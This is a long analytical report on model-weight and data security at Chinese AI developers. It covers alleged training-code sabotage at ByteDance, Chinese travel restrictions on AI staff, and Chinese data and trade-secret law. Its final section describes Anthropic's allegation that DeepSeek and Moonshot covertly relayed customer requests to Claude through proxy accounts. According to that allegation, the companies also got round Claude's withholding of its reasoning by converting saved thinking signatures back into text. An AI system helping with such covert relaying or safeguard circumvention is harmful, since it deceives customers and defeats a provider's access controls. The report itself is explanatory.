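ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, alleges that a doctoral intern surnamed Tian sabotaged a model-training project by tampering with its code in June and July 2024 because Tian was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August and later sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Tian has repeatedly denied involvement. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that such lawsuits are common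 in China but rarely target an intern or seek so much money.

Social-media posts had put the damage far higher, at up to $10 million, and mentioned 8,000 graphics processors. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated" and said its large models were unaffected. ByteDance had good reason to play the damage down. The amount it sued for is a rough check on the damage, since legal experts thought it matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. However, a company may claim less from a student than it lost.

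This kind of sabotage is an attack on integrity. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so colleagues can spend weeks looking for a bug that someone keeps reintroducing. The alleged tampering spanned two months, which suggests the team either had no record of who changed what or did not check it. The same access can also threaten confidentiality, because someone who can alter a team's training code can often read the checkpoints it produces, though nobody has accused Tian of copying any.

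### Why no confirmed theft is weak evidence of safety

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of unreleased weights or checkpoints from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. This is some evidence that staff aren't casually passing unreleased models around, because if they were, a copy would probably have appeared on a file-sharing site by now.

The public record contains much less evidence about careful thieves. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A company that does notice has little to gain from announcing the theft. ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 but confirmed this publicly only in October, after rumours had spread. A rival or intelligence service that stole a model would also keep quiet. Once the developer publishes the model, a stolen copy looks like any downloaded copy.

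A Beijing court case shows how the copying of an AI model can come to light. It is described in *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from a Communist Party legal office (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室). In June 2020, a company launched an AI filter that turned people into cartoon characters. Seven weeks later, a competitor released a filter whose pictures had the same style and the same defects. Technical experts compared the two models and found their structure and the data in their layers highly similar. The competitor said that a contractor had developed its model independently, but could not prove it. The court ordered the competitor to pay 1.6 million yuan, including costs, and an appeal court upheld the judgment.

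That model was already in a public app, so the case doesn't involve unreleased weights. The copying was discovered because the competitor sold a lookalike product publicly. A thief who used a stolen language model privately, or only studied its design, would give the owner nothing to compare with its own model.

Most of the exposed data that researchers find is user data, because the systems outsiders can reach mostly handle user data. Alibaba and Zhipu do not appear in the incidents below, which may reflect good security, less scrutiny or luck.

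| Incident | Date | Asset at risk | Source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on DeepSeek's service | January 2025 | Availability; possibly user passwords | The Record, Sankaran | Strong on the disruption, weak on the attackers |
| Flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app | February 2025 | Device data, stored logins | NowSecure | Strong on the flaws, weaker on the harm |
| Prompts sent to Volcano Engine | January–April 2025 | User prompts and device data | Radio Free Asia, Korea JoongAng Daily | Strong; DeepSeek acknowledged it |
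| Visits to links sent through MiniMax | July–November 2026 | User prompts, private code | The News International | Fairly strong on the exposure, weak on who was responsible |
| Data smuggled out of Kimi's sandbox | Unknown | Files in a user's sandbox | elvec1o | Weak; one self-published test |
| M4's attack on MiniMax's infrastructure | 2026 | Internal systems | Ma | Moderate; company statement with few details |
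| Alleged sabotage at ByteDance | June–July 2024 | Training code, computing time | TechNode, Rogelberg | Strong on the dismissal; Tian denies the tampering |
| Copied cartoon filter | 2020 | Weights of a model already in use | 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室 | Strong; two courts agreed |

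## Who restricts the travel of DeepSeek's staff, and what does that protect?

DeepSeek's owner and the Chinese government both appear to restrict staff travel. By March 2025 High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was reportedly holding some engineers' passports. By May 2026 government agencies were requiring leading AI staff at private companies, including DeepSeek, to get permission before going abroad. These limits make it harder for foreign rivals to hire these people and for foreign governments to question them, but do very little to stop someone from copying a model's weights.

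Nearly all the reporting on the travel restrictions is based on a handful of stories in the Wall Street Journal, The Information and Bloomberg, which relied on anonymous sources. Many other outlets have repeated these stories, sometimes with mistakes.

### Advice to avoid the United States

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling the country's top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to a Reuters summary in the Taipei Times (2025), officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that Washington might have an executive detained to use as a bargaining chip. The Journal compared such a detention to Canada's detention of a Huawei executive at Washington's request during Donald Trump's first term.

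Officials in technology hubs including Beijing and Shanghai issued warnings but no official ban, according to GZERO Media (2025), so people could in principle ignore the advice. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports that executives were advised to visit the United States and its allies only when absolutely necessary. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had already declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*. That would fit the advice, but he may simply have wanted to stay at work during the busiest weeks in the company's history.

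### The passports at High-Flyer

In March 2025 The Information reported, citing three people familiar with DeepSeek, that the company's executives had recently forbidden some of the employees who develop its models to travel abroad freely. According to Firstpost's summary of the report, High-Flyer was holding some employees' passports to enforce the limits. Firstpost also quotes a journalist at The Verge, who wrote that the aim was to prevent leaks of information that "could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". Chinese law protects trade secrets for their commercial value and state secrets for national security.

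Nobody has confirmed who ordered the travel restrictions. The Information's wording attributes them to company executives, who had good reason to impose them because DeepSeek had just become famous and its engineers were very attractive to competitors. But officials were warning AI leaders about travel in the same weeks, and a private hedge fund would not normally worry about state secrets unless someone in government had raised the subject. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the executives acted with official encouragement, but no published account describes an official instruction.

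The number of people affected is also unknown. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time and High-Flyer about 200. Since the limits covered only some of the model developers, they probably applied to fewer than a hundred people. It is not known how long High-Flyer kept the passports, whether staff could get them back for a family holiday, or what happened when somebody resigned.

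Holding passports is a simple and effective control, because nobody can board an international flight without one. But it is legally weaker than an exit ban. Song and Guan, two lawyers who analysed China's new exit rules for the firm Han Kun, distinguish between an organisation keeping its people's travel documents and an authority formally forbidding someone to leave. Border officers are under orders to stop the traveller only when an authority has imposed a ban. Song and Guan were writing about public officials, whose employers often hold their documents, but there is no obvious reason why a private hedge fund would have more power than a government office.

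### Investors and headhunters

Two other sources told The Information that the government of Zhejiang, the province where High-Flyer has its headquarters, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person.

Screening investors matters for security because, before putting in money, they want to know what a company will release next, what its models cost to train and which employees it could not do without. A competitor or a foreign government could learn a lot by posing as an investor or talking to a real one. Screening also gives officials influence over who owns the company.

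Beijing would probably have approved of the investors that DeepSeek later accepted. They included Tencent, CATL and the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek might have chosen them without any screening, though, so the list is weak evidence that Zhejiang turned others away. The government has since put similar pressure on other developers. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that in late April 2026 China's main planning agency and several other bodies told companies including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American capital unless they had advance clearance.

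Zhejiang's authorities may also have told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek, but the evidence is poor. The claim appears in Noqta's secondary account of Bloomberg's reporting on travel limits, but not in Bloomberg's own article. If the claim is true, the instruction would address a risk that travel limits don't, because an engineer without a passport can still join a rival in China.

### Approval from the government

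Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun restricting travel by people in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the private companies involved. The restrictions cover founders, researchers and executives, who need approval from "relevant authorities" before they go abroad. Officials decide whom to restrict by considering how much a person's work matters to the country, not only their rank or employer.

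Some AI engineers at private companies already had to report their foreign travel plans, Bloomberg's sources said, though they did not necessarily need permission. State-owned enterprises have long held their senior executives' passports, and Beijing has for years limited travel by nuclear scientists and prominent academics. The change was that the government itself was now deciding on trips by employees of private companies.

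DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Bloomberg could not establish how many people the limits covered, how senior they were, or which roles officials might add. Its article also leaves out which agency grants approval, how long decisions take and how often requests are refused. Without approval times and refusal rates, it is unclear whether the limits are an inconvenience or close to a ban.

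The Next Web's version of the story says that top researchers at private companies are surrendering their passports to their employers, but Bloomberg's article mentions this practice only at state-owned enterprises. The Next Web also dates the DeepSeek case to 2026, a year too late. Bloomberg's report is not evidence that the practice has spread to other private developers, though it may well have.

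Bloomberg's sources said the policy wasn't necessarily linked to the case of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing ordered Manus and Meta to undo Manus's sale to Meta. During the investigation, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. In July the government published a rule that covers such cases.

### The rules of 15 September

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the new exit and entry regulations on 29 June 2026 and published them on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Most of the 19 articles have nothing to do with technology. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the government's English summary, describes aims such as protecting travellers' rights and warning them about dangerous destinations.

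In the official Chinese text, the last paragraph of Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other State Council departments forbid a Chinese citizen to leave the country if that person has violated rules on export control, technology import and export, or similar matters. The ban applies only if the violation could endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Article 4 limits its other exit bans to between six months and three years, but it sets no time limit for this one.

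Lawyers and analysts disagree about how far this power reaches. Song and Guan say the authorities can't stop someone from leaving merely because of their job or employer, without a prior violation. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, thinks the article gives a clear legal basis for bans wherever there is a risk to national security, even without a breach of export-control law. Song and Guan's reading fits the wording better. The English version in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) also applies to a citizen who "violates" the rules "in ways that may endanger" security.

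However, the first condition may not be hard to meet. Song and Guan warn companies that cloud storage, remote access, portable devices and even conversation might count as transferring controlled technology abroad. An engineer who explained a training method to a former classmate in California could therefore break the rules without sending a file. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders will learn how China applies the rules only "after there are cases of implementation" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

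Anyone who receives a ban should also get written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it. Article 6 allows the authorities to withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since the technology bans exist to protect a form of national security, the exception could easily become normal practice, and a researcher might find out about a ban only at the airport.

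The regulations don't account for the approval system that Bloomberg described in May because, as Song and Guan point out, they create no new general requirement to ask permission before leaving China. The country's exit and entry law already allowed State Council departments to bar people from leaving if their departure might harm national security, so officials may be relying on that older power, or on no published rule at all. Separate rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, also restrict sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Those rules could affect a company that wants to open a research office in Singapore.

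### Spouses and children

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the limits had spread to the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking. These relatives now need permission to go abroad, even for a short trip, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement. Officials plan to extend it to more people over time.

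The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, citing the same report in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), says the measure doesn't stop all of these people and their families from leaving, and that it's unclear whether it applies to the relatives of everyone on the list.

If an engineer's spouse and child must stay in Hangzhou while the engineer attends a conference in Vancouver, the engineer has a strong reason to come back. Officials could therefore approve more trips by engineers and still worry less about defection. But family limits also restrict people who hold no secrets, such as a teenager who wants to study in London. Article 4 doesn't provide for these limits either, since it covers only citizens who have broken the rules and does not mention relatives.

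### What a travel limit can protect

The Decoder notes that these controls contrast with DeepSeek's image as a champion of open-source AI. The two are easier to reconcile because engineers know things that a released model doesn't reveal. A downloaded model contains the result of training, but it does not show which designs failed, how the team rescued a run that was going wrong, or what the team plans to try next. A rival that hires the right engineer learns much of this within weeks and can keep asking questions. Travel limits are best suited to preventing the loss of this knowledge.

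Even against foreign recruitment, travel restrictions work mostly at the last step. A foreign company can find an engineer online, interview them by video and agree on a salary before the engineer has to travel. The engineer could also work from home as a paid adviser, though this would be illegal if the advice contained protected secrets.

The limits also reduce the risk of coercion abroad. A foreign police force can arrest a visitor, border officers can search a phone or laptop, and an intelligence service can make threats more easily on its own territory. An engineer who stays in China avoids these risks. But a company can reduce some of them more easily by giving travellers an empty laptop and temporary accounts. Song and Guan recommend controls in proportion to each employee's role, with written records and clear limits on what the traveller may discuss.

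Travel restrictions don't protect files from a remote intruder. Wiz reached DeepSeek's open database from outside the company, and even a perfectly enforced travel ban would not have protected model weights if they had been stored there.

A travel limit also doesn't stop an insider who stays in China. Someone with access to a checkpoint could upload it to a foreign server from Hangzhou, or copy it to a drive and give it to a buyer in Shanghai. The limit does give a potential thief one reason to hesitate, because it's harder to escape prosecution without a passport. But it may also create resentment among people who still have access to the company's systems. ByteDance alleged that an intern sabotaged its training code out of unhappiness over resources, and losing the right to travel seems a more serious grievance. Nobody has reported a similar case at a company with travel limits.

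Theft by an insider calls for different measures, such as restricting who can read the weights, recording every copy and blocking large transfers out of the network. The travel reports do not show whether DeepSeek does any of these things. They suggest that someone in the company or the government took the loss of secrets seriously by early 2025, weeks after DeepSeek had left its logs open to the internet. Concern about engineers leaving does not necessarily extend to the security of servers.

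### The costs, and the reasons to leave early

The restrictions most obviously hurt the staff, who may have to ask permission to see relatives abroad or take a holiday, and who lose much of their bargaining power if they can't accept a foreign offer. Information Age quotes Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, on American companies offering "sport star salaries" of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. An engineer who could earn even a small fraction of that is giving up a lot of money by staying.

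Staff may also have no way to object. The Next Web calls the surrender of passports an exit ban "applied informally and without judicial review". The September rules could be better for engineers in this respect, since a formal ban normally comes with reasons and a way to challenge it. But most people would not get that benefit if officials kept using unpublished lists and saved the formal procedure for a few.

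The travel restrictions may also hurt recruitment. Walsh thinks China has done a "very good job" of bringing AI talent home in recent years, but says that these moves now look like "one way journeys". A Chinese researcher in California who is considering a job at DeepSeek would have to consider whether they could leave China again. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

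China is also trying to attract foreign scientists with a new visa and generous grants. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The approval system that Bloomberg reported in 2026 can't explain the 2025 figure, and Article 4's bans apply only to Chinese citizens. But foreigners who don't know the exact wording may still decide that working on AI in China is risky.

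Scientific exchange is harder to measure. Most of the large machine-learning conferences take place outside China. Researchers who stay home can read the papers and watch the talks, but they miss the private conversations in which others admit what didn't work. Officials worry that Chinese researchers will give away information in those conversations, but the researchers also learn from them. Because China is still trying to catch up with the United States, it may well learn more than it gives away.

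Bloomberg also says that engineers with global ambitions might go abroad earlier in their careers. Officials add people to the list once their work has become important, so a graduate student or junior engineer is probably still free to go. Anyone who expects to be added later therefore has a reason to leave first. When the September rules came out, Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, advised people to leave while they still could, according to Aboluowang's *北京新规第四条最恐怖* (2026), a repost of a Taiwanese news report.

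This argument seems right about the incentive, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Young engineers who want to leave need a place abroad to go, and the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers. The Next Web cites an 89% fall since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the United States, mostly before the reported limits on private companies. China's leading developers also offer interesting work and many skilled colleagues, which would keep many people at home anyway. Bloomberg reported the approval system only in May 2026, and a student who applied to a foreign university that autumn would not normally leave until 2027.

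## What do China's data-security laws require of an AI developer?

Chinese law requires every company that handles electronic data to protect it, and defines data broadly enough to include model weights. But no public law, official list or court ruling seems to place language-model weights in any class of data that requires stronger protection, so most of the detailed duties concern user records. Trade-secret law protects weights more directly, because it punishes people who steal them.

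### Ordinary, important and core data

The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021. Article 3 defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form" (Stanford DigiChina translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). Article 21 grades data by how much harm would follow if somebody leaked, altered, destroyed or stole it. Core data, the top class, covers matters such as national security and the "lifelines of the national economy". Government departments and regions draw up catalogues of the next class, important data, and everything else is ordinary data.

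The State Council's network data regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, define important data, which the law leaves undefined. In Sabio's translation (*Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, 2024), it is data from a specific field, group or region, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if it leaked. Companies must identify and declare such data themselves. In practice, according to the law firm CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026), whether a company counts as handling important data depends largely on whether the authorities have notified it.

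Even for ordinary data, a company must set up a security management system, train its staff, take technical precautions and fix weaknesses as soon as it finds them. After an incident it must tell users and report to the authorities.

A company with important data must also make a named person and a department responsible for the data's security, and assess the risks regularly. Rules in force since 20 August 2026 require an assessment every year and a report within 20 working days of finishing it. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* (2026) explains that the assessment must cover every system holding a copy of the data, as well as risks specific to AI, such as memorisation, in which a model repeats personal information from its training data. The rules only encourage companies with ordinary data to do an assessment every three years. The state sets separate, stricter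 rules for core data.

Before sending important data abroad, a company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It doesn't need this assessment if no department has told it, or announced publicly, that the data is important. Personal information has its own export rules, and the Data Security Law leaves controlled technology to China's export-control system.

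### Duties that apply to every online service

The Cybersecurity Law covers anyone who runs a network, including every company with a chatbot. The law's first revision since it took effect in 2017 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and improving the monitoring of AI risks, but gives developers no specific duty to protect their models.

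Article 23 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by Georgetown University's CSET, 2026) requires network operators to guard against intrusion and data theft, use measures such as encryption and backups, and keep network logs for at least six months. China sorts systems into five levels according to the harm a successful attack would do, and higher levels require stronger defences.

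The 2025 regulations add access control and authentication. DeepSeek probably broke both sets of rules by leaving exposed a database that Wiz opened without a password in January 2025, four weeks after those regulations took effect. The six-month requirement gives companies a reason to keep large collections of logs, but not to store readable conversations and keys in them. There is no public record of China penalizing DeepSeek for the exposure.

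Article 19 of the regulations requires generative AI providers to strengthen the security of their training data and of how they handle it, but does not mention the trained models.

The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers records that identify people, including most chat histories tied to an account. A company needs the user's consent or another legal basis to use these records, and must protect them with measures such as encryption and limits on staff access. If records leak, it must inform the regulator and the people affected, though it need not tell individuals if it has effectively prevented any harm. Under the 2025 regulations, a company with the personal information of more than 10 million people must also follow some of the rules for important data. DeepSeek almost certainly exceeds that number, so it would need to put a member of its management team in charge of data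 security, with the right to report directly to the authorities.

The fines below are for companies, in yuan. Most of the laws also allow smaller fines on the managers responsible.

| Breach | Usual fine | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to protect data (Data Security Law) | 50,000–500,000 | 2 million |
| Breaking core-data rules and endangering national interests (Data Security Law) | 2–10 million | 10 million |
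| Illegally sending important data abroad (Data Security Law) | 100,000–1 million | 10 million |
| Failing to protect a network (Cybersecurity Law) | 10,000–50,000 | 2 million for a large data leak, 10 million in exceptional cases |
| Neglecting the security of training data (2025 regulations) | Warning and order to correct | 1 million |
| Mishandling personal information (Personal Information Protection Law) | Warning, or up to 1 million for refusing to correct | 50 million, or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

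The official English version of the data-security law, the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), includes the highest band of penalties for illegal data exports, which DigiChina's translation omits. The 10-million-yuan fine in the Cybersecurity Law is mainly a threat to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects other companies to face fines of at most 2 million yuan in practice, or about $290,000, which is roughly 0.002% of the money DeepSeek has raised. Regulators can also suspend a company's business or revoke its licence, which would worry a developer far more than a fine.

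### Which class do weights belong to?

A file of weights on a server is an electronic record of information, so it is data under Article 3. It is probably also "network data", which the 2025 regulations define as electronic data that a company handles or generates through networks. On this reading, a developer has to protect an unreleased checkpoint with access controls and report certain thefts. The wording supports this reading well, but no regulator or court is known to have applied it to a language model's weights.

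Weights could also be important data. A model that helped people attack power stations might well meet the definition's test, which is whether a leak could endanger national security. However, no public catalogue is known to list weights, and officials don't seem to treat published ones as important data. Alibaba and DeepSeek openly send models abroad by uploading them to Hugging Face, an American site, and haven't announced any CAC assessment. Officials could still treat a more capable, unreleased model differently, and they could notify the company privately.

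The case for calling weights a state secret is weaker. Under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, information becomes a state secret when officials classify it through a legal procedure. They may classify information about science and technology, so they could classify the weights of a model built for the army, or of a commercial model they came to see as strategic. No public document shows that they have. The strongest hint is a journalist's suggestion that DeepSeek's travel limits might protect state secrets as well as trade secrets. Outsiders can't rule out a classification, because it might be confidential.

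### Trade secrets

China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, replaced its 1995 trade-secret rules on 1 June 2026. The new rules list data, algorithms, computer programs and code as examples of technical information that can be a trade secret, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations*. Model weights very likely count as "data", though they aren't listed by name.

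According to China Daily, information on the list is legally protected only if it is also unknown to the public and commercially valuable, and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it confidential. An unreleased checkpoint easily meets the first two conditions, but a developer that kept checkpoints on a server without a password could fail the third. For a company worth billions, the risk of losing legal protection may be a better reason to invest in security than a fine of 2 million yuan. Publishing a model ends the secrecy of that file but leaves the training code and unpublished checkpoints protected.

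In June 2024 a senior algorithm expert named Sun sent prompt templates, review rules and annotation specifications from a Hangzhou AI company to a firm he had registered in his wife's name. The firm used them to build a similar model. Hangzhou's market regulator fined Sun 350,000 yuan in May 2026. China IP Law Update's *China's SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected* (2026) reports that the national regulator published the decision that August as a model case. The case did not involve model weights, but if written instructions for a model can be a trade secret, the far more expensive weights presumably can be too. The company Sun worked for will have to sue separately if it wants compensation.

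A case over a copied cartoon filter concerned model weights, though those of a small image model. ByteDance's Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, sued the company behind the B612 camera app. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld protection for the model's architecture and parameters, which include the weights, under a general clause against unfair competition, but not under copyright law, according to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). The court did not rely on trade-secret law either, so a developer that cannot prove it kept its model secret could still have a claim, but it would have to show that a competitor used the model unfairly.

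Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, reports that Chinese healthcare AI companies treat model weights and training datasets as trade secrets and protect them with measures such as non-disclosure agreements. This suggests that the companies and their lawyers believe both qualify as trade secrets under the law, though a court could disagree.

The owner of a stolen trade secret can complain to the market regulator, sue for damages, or go to the police. China Briefing's *China Trade Secret Protection Provisions 2026* (2026) explains how companies can choose between these routes. The regulator can fine a thief up to 5 million yuan. Under Article 219 of the Criminal Law, stealing a trade secret can bring up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious, and three to ten years if they are especially serious.

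Passing trade secrets abroad is a separate and harsher crime. Article 219-1, which China added in 2021, applies to anyone who steals, buys or illegally provides trade secrets for a foreign organisation or person. The sentence is up to five years in prison, or at least five in serious cases. Prosecutors can bring the basic charge without showing serious circumstances, which they would have to show if the buyer were in mainland China. The Chinese term for "abroad" in such laws also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so an engineer who gave a checkpoint to a Hong Kong start-up could face this charge. Providing state secrets to foreigners carries a sentence of up to life imprisonment, or death if the harm is particularly grave.

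The 2026 trade-secret rules are also written to cover some conduct outside China, according to Morgan Lewis' *With New Regulations, China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026). A Chinese regulator would still struggle to collect a fine from a thief in California with no assets in China.

### A leaked chat log

Suppose DeepSeek's engineers find an open database containing the chats and phone numbers of two million Chinese users, and learn that someone has already copied it.

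A company that discovers a security incident has to start its emergency plan and fix the vulnerability immediately. It then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to fall under the reporting rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which took effect on 1 November 2025. A leak of more than one million citizens' personal information meets that threshold, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). DeepSeek would have four hours after discovering such a leak to report it to the CAC's provincial office, while an operator of critical infrastructure would have one hour.

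The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, translated in full by CBL Translations, let a company facing the four-hour deadline begin with basic facts, such as which system leaked, when, and what it has done about it. The company has another 24 hours to supply the likely cause and other details, and must file a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Because somebody copied the records, DeepSeek would also have to tell the police. DLA Piper's *China* (2025) notes that this requirement applies to any suspected cybercrime. DeepSeek would have to notify the users promptly by text message, email or public announcement, but the regulations don't specify how many hours it has to do so.

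The company could be fined under all three national laws, most heavily under the Personal Information Protection Law. The rules allow lighter penalties, or none, for an operator that took proper precautions and reported properly, so the company also has a reason to be honest.

DeepSeek's January 2025 data exposure might not have met the threshold for reporting within four hours, even if the reporting rules had existed then. Wiz counted a million log entries, which could have come from far fewer than a million users. DeepSeek would still have had to consider its general duties to fix the problem, inform users and report it.

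### A stolen checkpoint

If a DeepSeek engineer copied a checkpoint of an unreleased model onto a drive and sold it to a foreign company, most of the personal-information rules would not apply unless the model had memorised personal details. DeepSeek would have no users to notify, because none of their data had been stolen.

The duty to report is also less certain, because counting affected citizens doesn't help decide whether a theft of model weights must be reported. The CAC's guidelines also cover direct economic losses above 5 million yuan and thefts of important data that threaten national security. Training a large model costs far more than 5 million yuan, but DeepSeek would still have its own copy, so its lawyers could argue that its direct loss was small. A cautious company would report the theft within four hours anyway. If officials had classified the model as a state secret, the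 report would go through a separate channel.

If a company finds signs of a crime while handling a data incident, the 2025 regulations require it to report them to the police and help with the investigation. The engineer could then face prosecution under Article 219-1, and DeepSeek could sue for damages if it could show that it had kept the checkpoint confidential. DeepSeek might also have to explain to regulators why one employee could copy the file unnoticed.

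None of these reports has to become public. DeepSeek could lose an unreleased model, report the loss to several government bodies and comply with every rule without its customers or competitors hearing about it.

### When the state asks for data

Several of the same laws oblige companies to help the authorities. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when the police or state-security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The authorities must first go through "strict approval procedures", in DigiChina's translation, but the article doesn't specify who gives the approval or mention a court. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law adds a duty to provide "technical support and assistance". Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader, requiring all organisations and citizens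 to assist lawful intelligence work and keep what they learn about it secret. People who obstruct that work can be detained for up to 15 days.

Critics conclude that the state could gain access to everything a Chinese developer holds. On this view, strong passwords and careful engineers protect a user's chats from criminals but not from the Ministry of State Security. *Beijing's Latest Data Security Regulations*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, describes the 2025 regulations as part of a wider effort to bring data under government control, with a heavy emphasis on the Communist Party's leadership. The state could use the same powers to obtain unreleased weights, which are also data. Nobody has publicly documented a demand that DeepSeek hand over weights or chat records, but the secrecy rules would make such evidence hard to find.

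Ordinary supervision creates a smaller version of the problem. Regulators may inspect equipment and copy security documents. The annual reports on important data leave out the data itself, but describe the company's encryption, access controls and known weaknesses. An attacker who gained access to the regulator's files could use them to help break into the company.

Other governments also compel companies to hand over data. American police can get a warrant for stored messages, the FBI can demand some customer records without a judge's approval, and Britain's Investigatory Powers Act allows secret orders to technology companies. American protections are also weaker for foreigners. Under Section 702, a surveillance power that Congress renewed in 2024, a court approves general procedures each year rather than each foreign target.

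China's legal safeguards still differ from those in the United States and Britain. Article 38 of the Data Security Law limits government bodies to collecting the data their legal duties require, and obliges them to keep personal and trade secrets confidential. The 2025 regulations bar inspectors from collecting business information unrelated to data security and from using what they find for other purposes. But these limits depend mostly on officials restraining themselves and their colleagues. In the United States and Britain, a judge or an independent commissioner has to approve many of the most intrusive demands, and companies sometimes fight them in public. Microsoft refused in 2013 to give American prosecutors emails stored in Ireland and won in an appeals court three years later, though Congress then changed the law. No Chinese AI company is known to have openly challenged a demand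 from the security services.

For a foreign user, the practical difference is that an outside body is more likely to check an American or British demand than a Chinese one, and some American and British disputes become public. This doesn't mean that the Chinese authorities read DeepSeek's chats or hold copies of its models.

Chinese law is much stricter about requests from foreign governments. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, a company may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official permission, and it can be fined up to 5 million yuan if it does. A developer with customers in Europe or the United States could therefore receive a court order there that Chinese law forbids it to obey.

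## Did DeepSeek and Moonshot AI send their users' data to an American model?

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly passing some customers' requests to its Claude models and showing the customers Claude's answers. Neither company is known to have responded publicly. Sensitive data from customers of Chinese models very probably did reach Anthropic's servers. The evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot sent it there is fairly good but incomplete, because Anthropic has not published the records behind its claim.

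### How the alleged relay worked

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Buyers get around this through proxy services, which open accounts under false identities, often with stolen payment cards or keys, and resell access. Anthropic describes a relay that used these services in four steps.

1. A customer sends a request to what they believe is a DeepSeek or Moonshot model.
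2. The company forwards the request to Claude through the proxy's accounts.
3. Claude's answer comes back the same way, and the customer takes it for the work of the model they chose.
4. The company saves at least some of these exchanges to train its own models.

DeepSeek allegedly searched incoming requests for text that identified a coding harness, tagged the customers who used one, and relayed requests from some of them to Claude Opus. A coding harness is a program, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, that lets a model read a user's files and run commands, and people can connect one to models from several companies. The allegation doesn't cover people who typed questions into DeepSeek's phone app. Harness users may have had more to lose, because a harness often sends whole source files, and programmers sometimes leave passwords in them. Anthropic does not explain how Moonshot chose which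 customers' requests to divert.

Both companies also wanted Claude's reasoning, which it writes out before it answers and which is very useful for training another model. Anthropic withholds the raw text and returns a "thinking signature", a reference its system can use to look up the reasoning later. According to Anthropic, the two companies saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

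### How many exchanges involved customers

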